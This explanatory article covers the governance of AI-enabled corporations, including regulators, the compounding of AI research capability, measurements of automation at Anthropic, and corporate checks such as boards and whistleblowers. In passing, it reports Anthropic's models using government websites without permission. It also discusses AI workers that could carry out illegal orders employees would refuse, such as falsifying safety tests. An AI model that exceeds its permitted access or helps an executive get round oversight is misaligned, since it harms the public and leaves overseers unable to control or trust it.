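# Governing AI-enabled corporations: company control, regulation and regulatory capture

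## What an AI-enabled corporation is and who regulates it

An AI-enabled corporation is a company in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do a substantial share of the research, engineering, management or other work that determines what the company can do. The clearest examples are the companies that build the most capable AI models and use them to help build the next ones. Other companies buy AI from a supplier and run much of their business on it. All of these companies are subject to company law, which divides decisions among owners, directors and managers, and to regulation, which limits what a company may do to everyone else. Legislators and courts developed both for companies whose work was done by people whom an owner could dismiss and a judge could question.

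In AI, a model is a computer program that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of data. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using other software, without waiting for a person's instruction at each step.

### Three kinds of AI-enabled corporation

The most important words in the definition are "determines what the company can do", because many firms use AI somewhere. In a McKinsey survey of nearly 2,000 people, cited by Scientific American, 62 percent of respondents said their companies were at least experimenting with AI agents. A definition that included all of those companies would cover much of the economy and be of little use to a regulator. A rough test is to imagine that the company lost its AI for a year. It meets the definition if it could no longer make its product, or improve it at anything like the old pace, but not if it would only do the same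 things a little more slowly. The definition sets no numerical threshold for "substantial", and any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, since a tenth of a firm's work may include the decisions on which the rest depends.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. In its account of US policy, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes a definition of frontier models as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under this definition, a developer that stops improving its models drops out of the group as its rivals advance. A frontier developer is also an AI-enabled corporation if it uses its models for its own work, which is called internal deployment, whether or not it ever releases them. Its staff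 may be using a stronger model than any customer can buy, and that model may help them build its successor faster, a process known as compounding capability.

Other companies do not train leading models and run largely on AI they buy. In April 2025 Microsoft introduced the term "frontier firm" for an organisation in which AI agents do the core work while humans oversee them. According to BCG's *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals*, Microsoft expects every organisation to start becoming one within five years. Microsoft sells the software such firms would need, which is a reason to discount the forecast. The term is easy to confuse with "frontier developer", but a frontier firm may never train a model.

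Firms of this kind are exposed to whatever happens to their suppliers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone within about a day because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as the law professor Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The department lifted its restrictions less than three weeks later (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026), but in the meantime customers with no part in the dispute had to move their work to other models.

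The company with no human workers remains hypothetical. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described one in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Every worker and manager in his imagined firm is an AI. The firm can copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, as often as it can pay for the computing power. A central AI acts as chief executive, sending out specialised copies of itself and then absorbing what they have learned. Patel was 25 percent confident that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

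Real attempts have been much smaller. In 2023, João Ferrão dos Santos, a Portuguese entrepreneur, gave ChatGPT the role of chief executive, with a budget of $1,000 and one hour of human labour a day. It proposed an online shop for clothes designed with AI. In *The Impact of AI and New Technologies on Corporate Governance and Regulation*, Petrin (2024) collected this and similar stories and warned that they tend to be overstated. A company without workers would still involve people, because someone owns it and, in most countries, only humans can sit on its board. In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of the coming decades, the first fully automated corporations appear in 2032. They have human boards and are gimmicks that do not do very well.

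### Three cases

A bank would become an AI-enabled corporation if it handed its credit decisions and fraud monitoring to AI and let the human teams go, because its capacity to lend safely would then depend on the software. A bank that only uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions about balances and lost cards is not one. People still decide whom it lends to, how much capital it holds and which products it offers, and without the chatbot it would need a bigger call centre but otherwise carry on as before.

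A laboratory whose AI writes most of its code qualifies as an AI-enabled corporation. The share of code is an imperfect measure, because it counts routine lines as much as important ones and doesn't show who chose the experiments. But such a laboratory uses software to train and test its models, so the engineering determines what it can build next. Human review of every line would not change the classification, because the definition concerns who does the work, while a reviewer's power to reject that work is a matter of control.

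The trading firm with ten employees and thousands of AI agents also qualifies if the agents find the trades, test the strategies and place the orders, work that ten people could not do by hand. If the firm rents its models, it belongs with the companies that run on AI they buy. If it trains its own narrow models to predict prices, it is still not a frontier developer, because those models fall far short of the leading general-purpose ones.

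A small payroll does not determine whether a company is AI-enabled. IMD's *Beware of the billion dollar business with zero employees* reports that the delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees, about 340 for each employee. People do the driving, so the low headcount is no sign of automated labour. But algorithms at such platforms hire, evaluate, pay and dismiss the drivers. DoorDash may therefore meet the definition through its management, which counting only employees or deliveries would not reveal.

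### Who decides what inside a corporation

A corporation is a legal person separate from its owners, the shareholders. It can hold property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name, and its shareholders normally risk only the money they put in. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter, but they do not run the business. The directors form a board, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves major plans and monitors the results. The executives, or officers, make daily decisions and direct the staff.

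Petrin's article cites two surveys of how directors and managers spend their time. Directors told McKinsey that they spent 27 percent of their time on strategy, 20 percent on managing performance and only 9 percent on risk. In an Accenture survey across 14 countries and 17 industries, managers below board level spent 53 percent of their time on administrative coordination and control. Petrin inferred that AI could already do, or would soon do, more than half of managers' work and about a fifth of the board's. Both surveys are from 2018 or earlier, and the estimate for boards depends on his assumption about how much of each task calls for judgement. Still, they suggest that automation will reach managers well before directors. A company could then have an entirely human board that relies on AI-written reports about work done by AI systems.

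Directors and officers owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put another's interests ahead of their own. Petrin notes that they owe this duty to the corporation and only secondarily to its shareholders. They must not divert the company's money or opportunities to themselves, and they must inform themselves properly before making decisions. The usual remedy for a breach is a derivative action, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

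Outsiders cannot use that remedy. Suppose a board considers carefully, takes advice and lawfully releases a model that criminals use to break into a hospital's computers. The directors may well have done their duty to the company. The hospital would have to rely on negligence law or on a public authority with power over the developer. Much of the case for regulating companies from outside starts from this gap.

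### Statutes, rules and enforcement

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It often sets a general aim and leaves the detail to an agency, a public body with staff who know the field. The agency writes rules, which bind everyone they cover, and in the United States it normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments first. In an enforcement action, an agency or a prosecutor alleges that a particular company broke the statute or a rule, and seeks a penalty or an order to stop. The company can contest both the facts and the agency's authority in court.

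Commerce's move against Anthropic shows how these layers fit together. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. Under that statute, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those inside the United States. The bureau can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. Rozenshtein thought Commerce had most likely sent one. Such a letter is an order rather than a punishment, and enforcement would have followed if Anthropic had ignored it.

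Rozenshtein found the order's legal basis plausible on its face but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an "export". The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog treats the regulations as a strained fit, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export law unprecedented. No court settled the question before Commerce withdrew the restrictions.

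Presidents also issue executive orders, which instruct federal agencies but do not by themselves create duties for companies. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to a summary in the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

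A harder case came in October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government websites without permission. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a White House task force told the news site Axios that AI companies must now disclose and remedy such incidents. The task force named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Companies may comply anyway because they remember the June letter. But the demand rests more on the government's leverage than on law, since no statute or rule supports it.

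### The main public bodies

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford's contrast between the market-based American, rights-based European and state-centred Chinese models of regulation. The table lists the powers of the main bodies as of December 2026.

| Public body | What it can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | A licence before a company transfers controlled technology to foreigners; one letter can impose this on one company | Lawyers dispute whether remote use of a model is an export |
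| Commerce's AI testing centre (CAISSI) | Nothing; it tests models under voluntary agreements with developers | It depends on developers for access |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony; an end to unfair or deceptive practices and unfair competition | It cannot make a developer seek approval before releasing a model |
| US state authorities | Records, and penalties through the courts; in California, published safety frameworks and incident reports from large frontier developers | Laws differ by state, and the federal government may sue to overturn them |
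| European Commission's AI Office | Information, access for evaluation, and corrective measures up to withdrawal from the EU market; the Commission can fine a provider 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing; companies give it access by agreement | No statute gives it powers over companies |
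| Cyberspace Administration of China | A security assessment and a filing on the algorithm for public services that can sway opinion; correction or suspension of a service | Its generative AI rules exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China |

Most of these powers apply once a product reaches customers. They are poorly suited to internal deployment, where a frontier developer's strongest model may be doing its most consequential work. There are partial exceptions, such as California's requirement that large frontier developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and Commerce's June letter, which also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

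The American entries are also the least settled. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the US Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court, as Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025) explains. The order does not itself cancel any state law. Only an act of Congress or a valid federal rule can displace (pre-empt) state law, and a court decides whether the state and federal law conflict.

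Like its British counterpart, the US testing centre has no legal power. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until September 2026, when Trump told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", as Giella describes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May it had reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards so that its staff could test them fully, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British body receives, according to ABC News' *Staff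 at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House had also asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

### Three questions

How AI-enabled corporations are governed depends mainly on who controls them, what can constrain them, and what could lead regulators to serve the corporations' interests.

As AI takes over management, it becomes harder to tell who controls a company. Patel expected the AIs at the top of a fully automated firm to know everything about it, while outside shareholders would still know "roughly nothing". Governments have to constrain such firms, but they have lost much of their own expertise to industry. The field of AI began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022, according to *Silicon Sovereigns*, companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford University's AI index. If a testing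 body sees only what developers agree to show it, it has some reason to keep them content. That is one possible route to regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence over policymakers produces policy against the public interest.

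## How a company's capability can compound through AI

AI can make a company more powerful in four ways. It can speed up research into the next model, replace skilled staff with software that the company can copy, make a large firm easier to coordinate, and earn revenue to buy more computing power. These processes run at different speeds, and a law that slows one may not affect the others, though writers often treat them as a single process.

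### Four mechanisms

The most direct mechanism is faster research. A frontier developer's model writes code, runs experiments and checks results for the team building its successor. If the successor does this work better, the team's next project goes faster still.

An ordinary firm that wants another excellent engineer has to find one, outbid other employers and wait while the new hire learns the job. If a company's AI model can do that job, the company only has to start another copy. But each copy needs chips to run on, so with a fixed stock of chips, copying gives a one-time increase in output, and further growth requires a better model.

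A firm can grow larger when coordination takes less effort. People in a big organisation spend much of their time on reports, meetings and supervision, and sometimes work against one another. AI workers with the same information and aims might avoid most of that, which could let the company profitably take on more lines of business.

Better models bring in customers, whose payments buy the chips that train and run the next models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. The companies put much of that money back into computing. After Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its commitments to buy computing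 power at roughly $800 billion. He described "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

This loop depends on customers and investors, and it could weaken. Revenue growth normally slows as products mature, so the research group Epoch AI called the acceleration of 2026 "astonishing" in *An update on AI's most important number*. It considered whether the acceleration was a temporary surge that began in late 2025, when coding agents became good enough to sell widely. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, although Mowshowitz expected it to pick up again.

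### The growth equation

Economists who study growth often describe the advance of knowledge with an equation of this form:

dA/dt = θ R^λ A^φ

Here A is how productive a company's AI is at research, and dA/dt is its rate of improvement. R is the research effort, and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes the return on extra effort at any one time. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress; if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects further progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if the easy ideas are running out.

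With human researchers, R grows only as fast as the company can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C. Research effort is then R = A·C, because a model that is twice as productive gets twice as much work out of the same chips. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = θ C^λ A^(λ+φ)

The outcome now depends on λ + φ. If the sum is exactly 1, A doubles at regular intervals. If it is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if it is below 1, each takes longer. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

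| λ + φ | Length of the first three doublings | A after 18 months | A after 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17 and 24 months | 2.6 times the start | 5 times (just over two doublings) |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | 2.8 times | 8 times (three doublings) |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5 and 6 months | 3.2 times | 68 times (about six doublings) |

An agency might need three years to study a problem, publish a draft, consider comments and issue a binding rule. By then, the company's AI would be five times as productive as the system the agency had studied in the slow case, and 68 times as productive in the fast case. Halfway through, when the agency might be writing its draft, the AI would be at 2.6 times the starting level in the slow case and 3.2 times in the fast case, a difference that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. An agency that waited for clear evidence of acceleration would get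 it in the last year, with little time left to change the rule.

With λ + φ at 1.5, the equation makes A infinite after about 41 months, so some limit would have to slow growth before then. The 12-month figure is also only an assumption, and doubling A does not mean that a model is twice as dangerous or earns twice as much.

### Why the firm itself might grow larger

Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) gives an argument for why a company would absorb the businesses around it, which faster research does not explain. In some industries size is an advantage, because a large firm spreads its fixed costs over more sales and some products become more useful as more people join. Monopolies in different industries can also gain by merging, because the parts of one firm can supply each other at cost instead of each adding a markup. Dai weighed these gains against the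 cost of coordinating people, which rises faster than their number. At some size the extra cost cancels the extra gain, and the firm stops growing.

Dai next considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. If a company's workers were all AGIs that wanted what the chief executive wanted, none would hide bad news from a manager or protect a department at the firm's expense. The costs of conflicting aims would almost vanish, while the advantages of size would remain. Dai concluded that such companies could grow far beyond today's largest. On grounds of efficiency alone, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not run the whole economy.

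Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned several of these steps in the comments under Dai's post. Shah had found the plans of the large companies where he worked too big and complicated to understand, though he didn't disagree with them. Loyal AI workers might face the same difficulty. Dai replied that a company could run its divisions almost as separate firms and step in only where cooperation was useful. Shah came to accept that conflicting aims are the larger problem, but he still expected competition law and voters to stop a company from growing without limit. Dai thought such barriers would weaken in countries that had to compete with more centralised rivals. He also recalled that many Western intellectuals once expected Soviet planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future, as he was doing.

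The premise most in doubt today is that AI workers share the chief executive's goals. Anthropic's models used government websites without permission in 2026, which suggests that even a leading developer cannot yet rely on this premise. A firm that must monitor its AI workers closely keeps some of the coordination costs that Dai expected to disappear.

Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* assumes AGIs that can do basically any human job, so the only cost of filling a post is computing power. A company could spread the expense of training over thousands of copies, so it could give each copy deeper expertise than a person could acquire. It would then use more computing power on the decisions where extra thought is most valuable. Patel imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on an AI chief executive that could test thousands of strategies before choosing one.

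Patel also argued that excellent companies do not reproduce today because their culture and know-how depend on particular people. An automated firm could copy itself into a new industry, keep the versions that did well and copy those again. He also drew on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because organising some work internally costs less than buying it on the market. By that reasoning, firms should grow if AI cuts internal costs sharply.

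Patel stopped short of predicting a single company that runs everything. A firm that buys and sells in a market learns from its losses when a plan is wrong, but a firm that supplies itself with everything can keep following a bad plan for longer. Shah similarly worried that if a division became a monopoly, its parent company would have no alternative supplier. These objections leave room for a few enormous firms, which would still be hard to govern. Neither argument includes a date, and both depend on AI that can do every job in the company.

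### AI's share of the work at Anthropic

The most detailed public figures on automation inside a frontier developer come from Anthropic. The company disclosed in an amended prospectus that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ (*Anthropic discloses that Claude wrote over 90% of codebase contributions*, 2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as the 2024 average. For the second quarter, the company had reported an eightfold increase and a Claude share of over 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

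The figures are Anthropic's own count, but they carry some weight because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks being sued. Still, the jump from eightfold to 45-fold between one quarter and the next probably includes a good deal of routine or disposable code, so it isn't good evidence that the research went five times faster.

A second measure, which Anthropic published in September, deals with research more directly. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its own successors. The Chinese news site ifeng described the method in *Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several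 levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI working entirely alone).

By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

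Part of the rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months may come from how the scale works. If AI improves a little at many tasks that were already close to the line between collaborating and leading, a large share of them can cross it at once. The grader is also a version of Claude, so if it tends to overrate or underrate Claude's contribution, that error could affect the whole index. Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators check such figures.

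### How much faster the research goes

A company can automate most of a job and still gain little speed. If engineers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that half instantaneous, they finish only twice as fast, because the other half still takes just as long. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude began to produce more code than its staff could comfortably review.

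Estimates based on code alone are therefore sensitive to assumptions. In a July note published by METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, the researcher Thomas Kwa tried to convert Anthropic's eightfold increase in code into a gain in research output. If coding had taken half of researchers' time and they could shift their effort towards tasks that had become easier, a standard economic formula gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions. The same formula would turn the later 45-fold figure into a 6.7-fold gain, so the estimate depends heavily on the value of a line.

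Staff surveys have not worked much better, partly because people misjudge their own speed. After Anthropic reported a survey in which employees estimated a roughly fourfold productivity gain, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. In May 2026, METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

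The strongest independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had a small team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on model performance, computing power, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

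The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

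METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it. The guess about AI's share deserves more caution than the speed itself, because progress has recently accelerated for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration across the industry to April 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason through problems step by step. METR's comparison starts from that faster pace, so its result is a further acceleration.

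Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public can read METR's judgement and the overall numbers, but must largely trust METR on how it got from the numbers to the judgement.

### Computing power and slow experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. If AI produces ideas faster than the available chips can test them, some ideas have to wait until chips are free. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Under this formula, ten times the labour on the same chips yields only about three and a half times the progress.

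That weakens the feedback loop in the growth equation. In the fast case, with λ at 1 and φ at 0.5, the combined exponent falls from 1.5 to 1.05 if AI labour counts only to the power of 0.55 and computing power stays fixed. Capability would then double about three times in three years, instead of six times. Growth would still accelerate, but so slightly that a regulator would hardly notice.

Tadepalli argued that AI also explains less of the recent speed-up than METR thought. A company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. When he accounted for this extra computing power, his estimate of AI's share of the speed-up fell below half. METR had ruled out training compute as the explanation, but that is a separate budget from computing power for experiments. A law based only on the computing power used to train one model would also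 miss the spending on experiments.

The dispute affects how far anyone can extrapolate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the doubling of speed as evidence that a shortage of computing power does not tightly constrain progress, because progress had sped up as AI labour grew. But if computing power for experiments grew at the same time, Anthropic has not yet tested what happens when it stays fixed. Davidson thought shortages might constrain progress more later, and judged a runaway acceleration "far from inevitable". METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

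Physical experiments also limit how quickly capability can compound. Software research can run day and night inside a data centre, but a drug has to work in a body and a new chip has to be made in a factory. AI can shorten some of the steps. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its researchers, working with Claude, had cut the time needed to purify a protein particle from about three days to 90 minutes, a saving that JRJ also described. That made one laboratory procedure nearly fifty times faster, but AI has less room to shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for two years. Compounding should therefore go furthest in software and mathematics, and proceed more slowly in businesses that depend on factories, building sites or patients. Even frontier AI developers depend on the physical world for their chips and electricity.

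### Growing fast and pulling away

A company can grow very fast without pulling ahead of its rivals if they grow at the same pace. The race between AI developers looked close in the autumn of 2026. The leading American developers overtook one another within weeks, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind.

A lead measured in months can mislead, though, because the gap in productivity can grow or shrink while the delay stays the same. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, six months behind. When the leader completes its first doubling, it is about 1.4 or 1.5 times as productive as the rival in both the slow and the fast case. After three years, it is 1.2 times as productive in the slow case (λ + φ = 0.5) and almost five times as productive in the fast case (λ + φ = 1.5). A regulator that wants to know whether leads are widening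 should therefore look at what the leader can do that others cannot, as well as how many months ahead it is.

Rivals seldom advance independently of one another. They hire one another's staff, study published methods and learn from released products, which helps the company behind more than the one in front. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that could accelerate other developers, which suggests that it considers at least some of its advantage easy to copy. Internal deployment has the opposite effect, because a company can use a model for months before a competitor sees it.

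In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) argued that a few firms could come to supply much of the world's intellectual labour if leading AI systems continue to need vast capital and secret knowledge. He treated this as a tail risk, and one that becomes much less likely if other firms can catch up cheaply.

There is little evidence so far that any developer is pulling away. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. This might mean that Anthropic was pulling ahead of the rest, but METR also suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. The sales figures are also mixed. According to Financial Times figures collected by Willison (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion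 in July. But OpenAI's grew 35 percent in less than a quarter, to over $40 billion, and Anthropic's best model struggled to attract users while cheaper tools did well.

A company whose capability is growing rapidly can still be under state control. Anthropic was growing rapidly in June 2026, yet it withdrew two models within about a day of a government order. Governments may find it harder to know when to give such an order. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate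 just below two, with a caveat that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

By early November Anthropic was warning investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same policy and METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Only evaluators admitted by Anthropic could compare the public and private estimates, and they needed eleven weeks inside the company to produce an estimate ranging from 1.3 to 3.

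## Checks inside a company and what automation does to them

The people who run a company act on behalf of others, whose interests may differ from their own. A chief executive may want to run a bigger company than its owners need, or may hide a failing project from the board. Economists call this the agency problem. The agent is whoever acts, and the principal is whoever the agent acts for, a usage that long predates AI agents. The agent usually knows more than the principal, who therefore can't easily tell good service from bad. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that frontier AI involves a chain of such relationships: the public relies on governments, governments on AI developers, and boards on executives.

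Wei Dai argued that AI workers that did as they were told would ease the agency problem between managers and staff. ECGI's *Self-Driving Corporations?* also predicts lower agency costs inside companies, but harder oversight for directors. Employees are costly to supervise partly because they think for themselves, which is also why they may object when a manager does something wrong.

### The ordinary checks

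A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it learns most of what it knows from the managers it is supposed to judge. Company law therefore requires directors to look for problems. The leading case comes from Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies. It concerned Caremark, a health-care firm that paid about $250 million after federal investigators accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. In 1996 the judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to possible law-breaking.

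Delaware's Supreme Court later held that directors breach this duty if they make no attempt to create such a system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Careless monitoring is not enough, so shareholders rarely win. But in 2019 the court let a suit go ahead by shareholders of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people, because the board appeared to have had no regular way of hearing about food safety.

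A board that received only AI-written compliance reports would probably meet the first part of the test, because it would have a reporting system. A shareholder would have to prove that the directors knew the reports were unreliable. The duty also mainly covers breaches of law. Delaware's courts have been reluctant to extend it to business risks, even very large ones, so it would do little about a dangerous training run that no statute forbids. A Delaware court ruled in 2023 that senior officers owe the duty too, but an AI system that takes over an officer's work owes no legal duty and has no money to pay damages.

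Internal auditors test a company's records and controls. They normally report to a committee of the board, so that the managers they examine cannot suppress the findings. Other employees have no formal role as a check, but they can refuse an order, resign or report what they have seen. Even one resignation can matter. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". His departure caught lawmakers' attention, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

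### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, but talks failed, and late on Sunday the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them.

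By Monday evening, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept that offer unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

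The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision. But they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. Employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had a strong financial motive, because his dismissal put a planned sale of their shares at risk, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft made their threat to leave credible by offering them jobs and the computing power to continue their work. Staff and investors together had more practical power than the board, and they used it to restore an executive the board no longer trusted. So employees, who can themselves act as a check, can also weaken the board's check on executives.

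If AI had been doing most of OpenAI's work, a mass resignation would have threatened the company much less. The directors might have prevailed, but only if they controlled the models and the computers that ran them. If the chief executive or a cloud supplier had that control, the board could have lost the company even after overcoming the staff's opposition. OpenAI has since changed its legal structure, but a new charter would not by itself determine who has practical control of the models and computers.

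### How automation could remove a check

An executive who wants to do something illegal usually needs help. To falsify a safety test, for example, the executive needs someone to run the test, someone to approve the result, and others not to ask questions. If AI can replace those people and will obey orders they would refuse, the executive no longer needs their cooperation.

Large projects have needed many people, but people often go along with wrongdoing. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and it took outside researchers to expose the cheating. At Theranos, a blood-testing company whose machines did not work as advertised, two young employees did speak up, and their complaints helped bring the company down.

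The more people a crime involves, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each of n participants has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 99 percent for 500 people and just under 10 percent for ten. The figure for 500 is too optimistic because real colleagues share a culture and fear the same boss. Copies of an AI model are even more alike. If a thousand copies receive the same order, most will probably respond the same way, so as a safeguard they are closer to one employee than to a thousand.

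AI has not yet replaced most of the people whose help an executive would need, even at Anthropic. But an executive might only need to automate the few tasks from which an employee could work out what was going on.

Whether the AI would obey depends partly on its design. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argued that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should serve their principals loyally but refuse illegal orders. They thought current models could read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so programmers would not have to translate statutes into code, as earlier proposals had assumed they would. They also wanted the law to place duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person.

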